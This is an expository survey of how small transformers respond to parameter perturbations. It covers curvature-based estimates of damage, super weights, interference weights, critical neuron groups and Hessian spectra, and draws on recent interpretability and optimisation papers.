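# Sensitivity of small transformers to parameter changes, and the loss of generalisation that follows

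## What does it mean to perturb a transformer's parameters, and how is the damage measured?

A transformer is a neural network that makes a prediction from a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or single symbols), such as which token comes next. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts little by little. The small transformers that researchers build for controlled experiments have between about ten thousand and a hundred million parameters.

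Perturbing a transformer means changing some of its parameters, for example by adding noise to them or rounding them. Engineers round parameters on purpose to save memory, and further training on new data also changes them. Some changes leave the transformer's answers the same, while others ruin its generalisation, meaning its performance on data it did not see in training.

### Where the parameters sit

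Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson built a one-layer transformer for *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026). It has about 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The first matrix, the embedding, holds a row of 256 numbers for each token in the vocabulary, about 1.05 million parameters in total. The network looks up the row for each token in the text and adds a vector that encodes the token's position.

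Attention then moves information between positions. The network multiplies the vector at each position by a query matrix and a key matrix, and the product of one position's query and another position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one. The network also multiplies the vectors by a value matrix, mixes the results in those proportions, and uses a fourth matrix to feed the mixture back into the main stream of numbers. Together the four matrices have about 0.26 million parameters. Next, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 0.52 million parameters expands each vector from 256 numbers to 1,024, sets the negative numbers to zero and shrinks the result back to 256. A final output matrix, as large as the embedding matrix, produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Nearly three quarters of the parameters are therefore in the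 embedding and output matrices, with 18% in the MLP and only 9% in attention.

Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, which this one lacks. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives the usual definition, in which layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation, with a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. If the entries are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny and small differences between them become large. The effect of changing a weight elsewhere in the network can grow in the same way.

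### Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For language models it is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats. Guessing evenly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of 8.3 nats. The model that Turner and colleagues trained finished at about 3.33 nats, the same loss as guessing evenly among about 28 tokens. Networks that output a plain number commonly use the squared error instead.

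Training loss is the loss on the data used for training, and test loss is the loss on data held back from it. The generalisation gap is test loss minus training loss. When a language model is trained on each text only once, every batch is new, so the gap is close to zero and test loss is the measure to track. The gap opens when a network is trained on the same examples many times and can memorise them. To induce memorisation deliberately, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained an image-classifying transformer of 86 million parameters for 300 passes over a dataset in which 10% of the images had random labels. The network learned to reproduce 81.6% of the false labels.

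### Kinds of perturbation, and their size

The simplest perturbation changes one weight, or sets it to zero. Another adds independent random noise to all weights at once. Hahn and Rofin use Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Rounding, or quantisation, replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarse grid. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces weights from 16 bits to 4. Theorists often treat the rounding error as noise, although it is not random, and the form of the noise depends on the number format. *Q-PACE* (2026), a method for training with rounded weights, has one formula for noise of equal strength on every weight and another for floating-point formats, where the error is modelled as proportional to the weight. A worst-case perturbation moves the weights a fixed distance in the direction that raises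 the loss most.

The absolute size of a change means little on its own, because noise of 0.02 shifts a weight of 1 by 2% and a weight of 0.05 by 40%. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) therefore scales the noise on each matrix to a fraction of that matrix's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also matters whether a figure refers to each weight or to all the weights together. Noise of standard deviation σ on each of N weights has a total length of about σ√N, so 0.02 per weight in a model of 2.9 million parameters gives a total length of about 34. Watts and colleagues train with a worst-case radius of 0.05 for all the weights together, which is less than a hundred-thousandth per weight when spread evenly over 60 million weights. Even relative sizes do not make every comparison fair, since some networks compute the same function with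 differently scaled weights and differ in sharpness.

Damage can be measured as the rise in loss or as the loss after the perturbation, and the two measures can rank models differently. In the comparison of Muon and AdamW, two rules for updating weights, Muon's models had the larger rise in loss. With modest amounts of training data, they could still end up with the lower loss because they had started lower.

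### From the loss landscape to the cost of a change

One can picture the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the parameters. Write θ for the list of N parameters, L(θ) for the loss and δ for the list of changes. For small changes,

L(θ+δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The gradient g contains the slope of the loss in each parameter. The Hessian H is the N × N matrix of second derivatives. Its diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature of the loss along weight i alone, and its off-diagonal entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. Watts and colleagues drop the gradient term because long training makes it small, and according to *Align, Then Correct* (2026), existing rounding methods make the same assumption. With g set to zero, the increase in loss from each kind of perturbation can be derived in a few lines.

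If only weight i moves, by δᵢ, every term of δᵀHδ vanishes except one, and the loss rises by ½H_ii δᵢ². Setting the weight to zero means δᵢ = −θᵢ, so the loss rises by ½H_ii θᵢ². *SFMP* (2026), a rounding method for language models, estimates the total damage by summing these single-weight increases. This ignores interactions between weights, which can greatly change the total. For example, suppose the loss is 25(a+b)² and both weights start at zero. Moving either one alone by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.25, so the estimate for moving both is 0.5. The actual increase is 1 if both move in the same direction and zero if they move in opposite directions.

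The term δᵀHδ is the sum of H_ij δᵢδⱼ over all pairs of weights. If δ is random noise, independent across weights with mean zero and variance σ², then δᵢδⱼ averages zero when i ≠ j and σ² when i = j. Only the diagonal entries of H contribute, so the expected rise in loss is ½σ² tr H, where the trace tr H is their sum. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, prove an exact version for a network that fits its training data perfectly, with a remainder term because the curvature changes as the weights move.

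The Hessian H has N perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature along each is its eigenvalue. For a parameter change δ of length ρ, δᵀHδ is the sum of each eigenvalue times the squared component of δ along its eigenvector. This sum is largest when δ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, and the loss then rises by ½ρ²λ_max. A random change of the same length raises the loss by ½ρ² tr H / N on average, where tr H / N is the mean eigenvalue. In trained transformers, λ_max is far larger than the mean because much of the curvature is concentrated in a few directions.

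All such quantities are commonly called sharpness, and their opposite flatness, so the specific measure must be stated. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) defines worst-direction sharpness as the largest rise in loss within distance ρ, and average-direction sharpness as the mean rise over random directions of length ρ. For small ρ, the minimum with the least worst-direction sharpness is the one with the smallest λ_max, and the minimum with the least average-direction sharpness is the one with the smallest trace. Many papers simply report λ_max or the trace. Hahn and Rofin also average over directions, but they measure the mean squared change in the network's output instead of the rise in loss. This measure can be computed without knowing the correct answers, and it equals the rise in squared error only if the network was exactly right before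 the perturbation.

The Hessian H of a model with 2.9 million parameters has about eight trillion entries, too many to write out, but a computer can multiply it by a vector without forming it. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) describes the standard procedure, using held-out text. Repeatedly multiplying a random vector by H turns it towards the direction of greatest curvature, which gives λ_max. Averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v with entries of +1 or −1 estimates the trace, because the cross terms cancel as they do for noise.

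All of this holds only near the original parameters. Watts and colleagues point out that low curvature guarantees nothing about changes that go beyond the region where the loss is roughly quadratic. *VisionMX* (2026), a paper on rounding in vision models, notes that the approximation can fail when rounding errors are large or when a change pushes an activation across a kink in the network's function.

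### Why a small change can also help

Training drives the gradient of the training loss towards zero, but not that of the test loss. The two losses come from different samples of data, so their minima lie in slightly different places, as Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) note in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*. Let s be the shift from the training minimum to the nearby test minimum, and let H now be the Hessian of the test loss. At the training minimum, the test loss exceeds its value at the test minimum by about ½sᵀHs. Its gradient there is −Hs, which is generally not zero, and a small step along s lowers the test loss. In the image classifier VGG16, this excess contributed more to the test loss than the loss at the test minimum did. *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019) shows such a shift in another image classifier, where the training and test loss curves along one direction overlapped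 almost perfectly after the test curve was moved sideways by 0.4. Both studies used convolutional networks, but the algebra does not depend on the architecture.

For a single weight with positive curvature, the best change is −gᵢ/H_ii, which lowers the test loss by gᵢ²/(2H_ii). Random noise gives no such benefit on average, because each δᵢ has mean zero. The mean of g·δ is therefore also zero, and only the curvature term remains in the expected change in loss. In any single draw, g·δ has a typical size of σ‖g‖ and is negative as often as positive. It shrinks in proportion to σ, while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to σ², so very weak noise lowers the test loss in almost half of all draws. Above around σ = 2‖g‖/tr H, the expected increase from curvature is larger than the typical size of g·δ.

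Perturbing a model's weights sometimes improves its score. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added Gaussian noise to language models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of perturbations that raised a task score grew with model size. The smaller models were near local peaks of accuracy, where most changes did harm. Selecting the best perturbed copies and combining their answers by vote produced large gains. But Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, got similar gains without changing the weights. They added a fixed random bias to the output logits, then used the same selection and voting procedure. This raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for perturbed weights. A higher score after perturbation, selection and voting is therefore poor evidence that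 better weights lie nearby.

The experiment by Merullo and colleagues is cleaner, since it uses one edited network and no voting. They removed the directions with the lowest average curvature over the data from two MLP blocks of their image classifier. The share of false labels that the network reproduced fell from 81.6% to 3.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

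"Perturbations harm generalisation" can mean that they raise the test loss or that they widen the generalisation gap, but a higher test loss does not imply a wider gap. Under random noise, the expected change in the gap is ½σ²(tr H_test − tr H_train). If the training and test losses have the same curvature, noise raises both equally, so a network can become useless while its gap stays the same. By contrast, the edit by Merullo and colleagues made the network worse at its training labels but better on new images.

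On the most ambitious reading, networks with sharper minima generalise worse even when nobody has perturbed them. *ZENITH* (2026) gives the usual argument. The test landscape is roughly the training landscape shifted by some Δθ, so the test loss at the training minimum exceeds the training loss by at most ½λ_max‖Δθ‖², and a smaller λ_max means a smaller penalty. But this is only an upper bound. The actual penalty depends on the shift's length and the curvature along it, and the shift may differ between flat and sharp solutions. When Bradley and colleagues trained VGG16 with noisier updates, the curvature fell but the shift grew.

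Training can make a small transformer more robust to parameter changes without making it generalise better. Watts and colleagues trained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which lowers the loss at a nearby, deliberately bad setting of the weights. Before any perturbation, these models' loss on new text was similar to or higher than that of ordinarily trained models. After 60-million-parameter models were trained further on computer code, to the same level of skill, loss on their original kind of text rose by 0.1 for the SAM-trained model, compared with 0.5 for the ordinarily trained one.

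### A finished network and one that trains on

The expansion above describes a finished network, whose weights stay fixed after the perturbation. A perturbation during training also affects every later update, because each update depends on the weights it starts from. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, changed the weights of a 76.8-million-parameter model by a nominal 10⁻⁵ at one checkpoint (a saved state of the network), then trained the changed and unchanged copies on identical data. After 200 steps, the two copies had nearly the same validation loss but disagreed on the most likely next token in 35.7% of cases. The curvature at the checkpoint is not enough to predict such an outcome, which also depends on the running averages of past gradients that the training rule carries from step to step.

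## How much harm can changing a single parameter do?

Zeroing one weight of a small transformer usually changes its loss by less than a thousandth of a nat. But in several larger models, zeroing one particular weight destroys the model's ability to write coherent text. The harm depends on how large a signal passes through the weight and on whether the rest of the network can compensate.

### Removing raw weights one at a time

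The most direct test is to zero each weight separately and measure the loss on held-out text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) came closest to this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, where they zeroed single MLP weights in four small transformers. Two were dense networks, Pythia-70m (about 70 million parameters) and a model trained on simple stories. The other two were sparse, because training had forced 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. The changes in loss ranged from below 10⁻⁶ nats, too small to measure reliably, to above 10⁻³. The sparse models had a sizeable group of weights with effects of at least 10⁻⁴ nats. The dense story model had very few, and the sample from Pythia-70m had none.

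Changing a parameter can have a small effect on average but a larger one in rare contexts. One weight in the sparse story model mattered little except around words such as "called", "shouted" and "voice".

These figures may understate the worst case. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim were testing whether a short description can predict when a weight matters, so they sampled weights at random, and only from MLP layers. Pythia-70m has about 12.6 million MLP weights. Even a random sample of 10,000 would have less than one chance in a thousand of including any particular one, so it could easily miss a handful of critical weights. Nobody appears to have published an exhaustive scan of the raw weights of a small language transformer, although it would be feasible. A model with 2.9 million parameters would need 2.9 million evaluations, or about 34 days of computing at one second each. The curvature formula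 for a single weight takes much less computation, but it is least reliable for large effects, which are the ones a scan would be meant to find.

### Virtual weights and interference

Turner, Wu and Batson's study in the Transformer Circuits Thread is far more thorough, but they count a different kind of weight. In their one-layer transformer, the token "IN" contributes directly to the score of "utions" as the next token. The size of that contribution is the dot product of the embedding row for "IN" and the output column for "utions". This dot product is a virtual weight, and every pair of input and output tokens has one.

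Similar products describe the paths through attention. For the MLP, Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a wider network that approximates the MLP's output using 4,096 features, which are easier to interpret than the original neurons. The whole model then has about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times its number of raw parameters.

A virtual weight is therefore not a parameter that can be changed on its own. Changing one number in the row for "IN" shifts the virtual weights from "IN" to practically every output token. No edit to the original parameters removes only the connection from "IN" to "utions".

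Because many virtual weights share a small number of parameters, some of them are by-products of that sharing. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, demonstrated this in a small network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. In 20 dimensions, at most 20 directions can be perpendicular to each other, so the features overlap and the network acquires connections between unrelated ones. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the useful connections were strongly positive in both copies, while the accidental ones in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They call the accidental connections interference weights, which either do nothing useful or make the predictions worse.

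### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the output, whether for better or worse. It approximates the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the predictions with and without the weight. If a weight w connects a source of strength s to the logit of token j, which has predicted probability pⱼ, then

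effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

For the direct path from "IN", s is 1 wherever the current token is "IN" and 0 elsewhere. Because of the factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), a large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose one weight of size 1 leads to a token with probability 0.00001, and another of size 0.5 leads to a token with probability 0.5. At each occurrence of the source token, the smaller weight has about 6,000 times the effect of the larger one.

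Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. It is positive if removal raises the loss and negative if removal lowers it. At a position where the source is "IN", removing w lowers the logit of token j by w. Since the loss is the logarithm of the softmax denominator minus the logit of the correct token, it changes by

ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − e⁻ʷ)), plus w if j is the correct next token.

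If w is positive, the logarithm is negative, so a positive weight leading to a token that is never correct does harm whenever it has any effect.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is such a case. Turner and colleagues found it while examining how the model completes ACETYLCHOLINE, where the last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set. The attention and MLP paths also give their highest scores to wrong tokens, "ely" and "ATION" respectively. The latter would produce the non-word ACETYLCHOLINATION. The correct "E" has the highest overall score because every path gives it a fairly high score.

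The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful, but it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths already make "utions" very improbable. If its probability were one in a million, removing the weight would lower the loss by at most about a millionth of a nat at each "IN". Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the weight, and any change to the underlying parameters would also disturb useful connections. When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both plausible continuations of a capitalised word.

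Among the weights from "IN" to the logits, effectiveness spans about ten orders of magnitude. The median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum, while the median size is about a third of the largest, so a weight's size can be a poor guide to its effectiveness. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest virtual weights, which lead to the Chinese full stop and to pieces of Chinese characters, are very helpful.

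Most virtual weights matter little, even when many are removed at once. Removing the least effective 45% raised the loss on held-out text by 0.00015 nats, from a starting value of 3.38. Removing 70% raised it by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Keeping only 1% badly damaged the model's performance.

In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and about 40% were harmful, although many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The harmful effects added up to about a thirteenth of the helpful ones. In every family of connections, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of the most harmful one, which suggests that harmful weights persist mainly where they do little damage.

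A typical virtual weight contributes very little. The model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing, and dividing this reduction equally among the 331 million virtual weights would give each 0.000000015 nats. We can't derive a figure for a raw parameter from this, because changing one alters thousands of virtual weights at once, and the effects can reinforce or cancel each other.

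### Why one weight can ruin a larger model

If a weight changes by Δw and its input is x, its contribution to the next layer changes by x·Δw, so the same change does more damage where x is large. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, observed this in OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, slightly above the range of small transformers considered here. They stored its weights as 8-bit integers and flipped bits at random, as a hardware fault might. They measured the damage in perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and equals the number of tokens among which a uniform guess would have the same loss.

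In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal, but in 26 it exceeded 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. Each trial involved many flips, so Liu and Chen replayed those from some of the collapsed trials one at a time and found single flips that were enough to cause the collapse. In the cases they traced, the faulty weights all received input from the same activation channel, where values reached about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. Changing a weight on this channel could therefore disturb the layer's output at least 30 times as much as an equal change on a surrounding channel. Flipping a weight's highest bit is also a large change, since it can make a weight near zero about as large as the largest weight.

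Flipping a bit can make a weight much larger, but in some models setting a single weight to zero is enough to do severe damage. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one such weight in Llama-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and named it a super weight. When they zeroed it, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70% to 35%. Zeroing 7,000 other large-magnitude weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

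The super weight is in an early layer's down-projection, the matrix that shrinks the MLP's expanded vector back to its original size. One entry of the expanded vector is unusually large, and the super weight multiplies it into a huge activation in one output channel. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, then carry this activation through all later layers. The activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt. Zeroing the super weight shrank the activation by 75%.

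Yu and colleagues tested how much of the damage came from this loss by zeroing the super weight but restoring the huge activation in the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways, perhaps through its effect on other tokens. Without the super weight, the model gave too much probability to common words and punctuation. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

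Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six. The smallest was OLMo-1B, with about 1.3 billion parameters, so their list gives no evidence about transformers a tenth of that size. Liu and Chen's results are the better guide to those smaller models. They also show that this fragility depends partly on how a model represents its computation. Rotating the activations and weights together leaves a layer's output essentially unchanged but spreads the large activation over many channels. After such a rotation, it took thousands of bit changes to reproduce a particular failure that a single bit change had caused before.

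### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test on ten models. For five of them, they used positions that the earlier work had identified, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951, a factor of 3,663. Guessing evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens would give a similar perplexity. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Picking the best of four answers is evidently less demanding than predicting text. Mistral-7B was the only model in which they zeroed just one weight, and its perplexity grew too large to compute.

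Subramanian and colleagues had no list of super weight positions for the other five models, so they zeroed the two down-projection weights with the largest magnitude in each. This had no noticeable effect. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, perplexity was the same to two decimal places. They conclude that the super weight phenomenon does not apply to all language models.

Despite the null result, the five models may still have super weights, because Subramanian and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude and could have missed them. A super weight's importance depends on the product of the weight and its input, and ranking by magnitude ignores the input. Yu and colleagues had already found that removing weights larger than the super weight could be harmless, and they located super weights by looking for spikes in the activations entering and leaving the down-projection. Subramanian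 and colleagues acknowledge that this method may find critical positions that theirs overlooks. Their experiment does show that magnitude is a poor guide to importance. Testing whether the five models have super weights would require searching them for activation spikes and then zeroing the candidates.

*Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) provides better evidence that super weights are not universal. Wesel searched for activation spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. Every model had candidate super weights, but zeroing them stopped only one model, Qwen3-MoE, from writing coherent text. Some spikes remained after the candidates were zeroed, which suggests that those spikes had another source. Even this search could therefore have missed critical weights, but the results show that a large activation does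 not always depend on one indispensable weight.

Subramanian and colleagues also found that adjusting important weights can badly damage a model. When they trained only 100 supposed super weights of OLMo-1B on the science test, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. The paper is inconsistent about whether it chose the super weights by magnitude or by activation spikes, so we can't tell which property made them so sensitive.

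### Repairing the damage without restoring the weight

A later experiment on OLMo-1B tested whether a super weight is irreplaceable. Zeroing a single super weight raised perplexity from 17.4 to 2,884, which corresponds to a rise in loss from 2.86 to 7.97 nats. The experimenter then froze the damaged model and trained only corrections to the matrix row that had contained the weight, using the intact model's predictions as the target. After 400 short training steps, the loss had fallen to 3.23 nats, reversing about 93% of the increase.

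The patch spread its corrections over many entries of the row rather than simply restoring the old weight. Together, the corrections pointed in a very different direction from the original row and were almost three times as large. Keeping only the 16 largest made the repair much worse. All entries in a row feed the same output channel, so the patch may have rebuilt the missing activation from other inputs, although the experiment did not test this. The model apparently depends more on a certain signal in that channel than on the particular weight that normally supplies it.

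The same arrangement may explain why zeroing two weights does so much more damage than zeroing one. Both of OLMo-1B's known super weights lie in this row. Zeroing one multiplied perplexity by about 166, while zeroing both in the replication multiplied it by 3,663, although the two experiments used different text samples.

### Changes that are harmless alone and ruinous together

Testing parts one at a time misses damage that appears only when several fail together. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for small groups of neurons whose joint loss disables a model. They added noise to the input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Starting with the top-ranked, they then set the outputs of more and more neurons to zero (masking) until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Most of the critical neurons were outputs of down-projections, where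 masking one has the same effect as zeroing a whole row of weights, often thousands of them.

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the search ended with four neurons. Qin and colleagues then masked every possible combination of them:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| One | 18.1 to 18.5 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 0.06 to 0.09 |
| Three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 0.24 to 0.33 |
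| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.4 |

The four single increases add up to only 0.09 nats. Including interactions between pairs, as the Hessian does, raises the predicted increase from masking all four neurons to 0.27 nats, calculated from the table's underlying figures. That is about a fortieth of the actual increase. The collapse therefore depends on interactions among three or more neurons, which no quadratic approximation can represent. The final loss is also higher than a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary would give, so the damaged model assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

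Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct behaved similarly. Masking any one of its four critical neurons raised perplexity by less than 2%, while masking all four raised it from 13.5 to 386,563. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining neurons compensate until too few are left, but they did not test this directly.

Models like the five that seemed immune in the super-weight tests do have small critical parts, even if no single weight is critical by itself. Qin and colleagues found a critical group of 11 neurons in one of the five, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the two Llama models above are further-trained versions of two others.

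### One number that controls a whole matrix

Changing a single number can also do great harm if that number controls many weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into pieces. Each piece is the outer product of two vectors, u and v, so its entry in row i and column j is uᵢvⱼ. The piece takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v, multiplies u by the result, and adds that to the output. Braun and colleagues trained the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them on any given text.

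A later experiment used one of these pieces to remove the model's German. The piece belongs to a value matrix in the last layer's attention, and its automatically generated label mentioned only German. The experiment multiplied the piece by a number m and trained only m. Training on as few as about four German tokens raised the loss on German text to roughly 10.8 nats, the level of an even guess over the vocabulary, while the loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. The most effective m was negative, which reversed the piece's contribution. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but the model got worse at Italian, and a closer look at the text that activated the piece indicated that it was not purely German.

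The number m scales a whole component of the matrix rather than a single raw weight, so changing it from 1 adds (m − 1)uᵢvⱼ to each of the matrix's roughly 590,000 entries. The small amount of training data also understates how much text was needed, because splitting up the model and labelling its pieces had already required a great deal, including German. The model's English largely survived because the change affects the output only when the incoming activation has a component along v, and that component is usually small for English text.

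## Why do most random changes do little while a few directions do great damage?

Scaling one component of a matrix, as in the experiment that removed a model's German, moves hundreds of thousands of weights in one chosen direction. Random changes usually do much less harm because the loss rises steeply in only a few directions, and a random change barely moves the weights along any of them.

The steep and flat directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, and each usually combines many weights. Moving a short distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht².

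### One steep direction among a thousand

Suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, and the Hessian of its loss has one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 eigenvalues of 0.01. Moving the parameters a distance of 0.1 along the direction with eigenvalue 100 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5. Moving them the same distance along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01 raises it by 0.00005.

Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters, and its loss has curvature 100 along one eigenvector of the Hessian and 0.01 along each of the other 999. A random direction has, on average, a thousandth of its squared length along each eigenvector, so a random move of length 0.1 raises the loss by an average of ½ × 0.1² × (100 + 999 × 0.01)/1,000, or about 0.00055. A move of the same length along the steep eigenvector raises it by 0.5, roughly 900 times as much. Fewer than one random direction in 100,000 would raise the loss by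 even 0.01. The steep direction still accounts for 91% of the average increase, because the flat ones contribute so little.

The steep direction can be a combination of many weights. If its eigenvector is spread evenly over all 1,000 weights, moving any single weight by 0.1 also raises the loss by about 0.00055, so testing the weights one at a time would reveal nothing unusual. Moving every weight by 0.0032, each with the right sign, raises the loss by 0.5.

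### Measured spectra

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, estimated the Hessian spectrum (the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues) of several transformers, including language models with 11 and 125 million parameters and an image classifier with 86 million. Before training, the spectra were roughly symmetrical around zero. During training, most of the negative eigenvalues disappeared, leaving many eigenvalues near zero, called the bulk, and some much larger outliers. Convolutional networks had similar spectra, so the pattern is not unique to transformers.

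Redundancy among the weights can produce this pattern. *Depth, Not Data* (2026) derives it for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. In one with three 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5, each matrix passes on only five independent directions. Under simplifying assumptions, once the network fits its data, 25 of the 30,000 eigenvalues are large, 950 are smaller and the other 29,025 are zero. If the five directions are equally strong, the large eigenvalues are three times the smaller ones, because all three matrices contribute to each large eigenvalue and only one contributes to each smaller one.

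*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) proposes a more general explanation and applies it to transformers. A trained network lies close to a more symmetrical version of the same problem, in which large groups of eigenvalues are equal or zero. The departure from symmetry splits these groups into the bulk and the outliers.

The boundary between steep and flat directions may not be sharp. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied the language model Pythia-1B on a bracket-matching task. For each attention head and MLP, they computed the spectrum of the Fisher matrix, which is the Hessian of the KL divergence between the original and perturbed predictions. They found no gap in these spectra, so the number of directions that counted as steep kept rising as they lowered the threshold.

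A direction in the bulk can also matter a lot for a few inputs, because the Hessian averages over the data. If the curvature along a direction is 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest, the average is 0.01, the same as for the flat directions in the example above. This would explain how Merullo and colleagues could erase memorised labels by removing the directions with the lowest average curvature. *Interpreting Complexity* describes a related experiment on a small digit classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Varying the weights near their trained values raised the loss more on mislabelled examples than on normal ones.

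Some negative eigenvalues can remain after training. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) found very large ones in an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, so some parameter changes would have lowered its loss on the test text. The estimate is rough because it used ten steps of an iterative method and one dataset. Where negative eigenvalues are common, the trace is a poor measure of tolerance because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the sum.

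### Embeddings, attention, MLPs and normalisation

The damage a change does also depends on which part of the network it affects. *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) used the Fisher matrix to estimate the average curvature per parameter in GPT-2 small, with about 124 million parameters, and in a LLaMA model with 250 million. Embeddings had by far the lowest average, followed by query and key matrices, MLPs, and the value and output matrices of attention. Normalisation parameters had by far the highest. This order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and lasted to the end, but the averages showed no clear trend from one layer to the next.

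Curvature varied most within the embeddings, probably because some tokens are much more common than others. Changing a token's row affects the predictions only when that token occurs, so the average curvature is small for a rare token's row.

Normalisation parameters have high curvature because changing one can have much the same effect as changing many weights at once. After rescaling a vector, layer normalisation multiplies each entry by a trainable number called the gain. In GPT-2 small, each entry passed to an MLP is then multiplied by 3,072 weights, so raising its gain by 1% has essentially the same effect as raising all 3,072 weights by 1%.

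That does not make normalisation the main source of damage under random noise. If every parameter receives equally strong noise, the expected damage from a block is proportional to its average curvature times its parameter count. GPT-2 small has about 19,000 gains and 57 million MLP weights, so the gains would need about 3,000 times the average curvature of the MLP weights to cause as much damage. Gains are also usually much larger than individual matrix entries, so noise of the same absolute size changes them by a smaller percentage.

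In *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024) derive the exact Hessian of a single attention layer and use it to explain why query and key matrices tolerate more change than value matrices. In an untrained one-block transformer, the Hessian entries for the query matrix were about a hundred times smaller than those for the value matrix.

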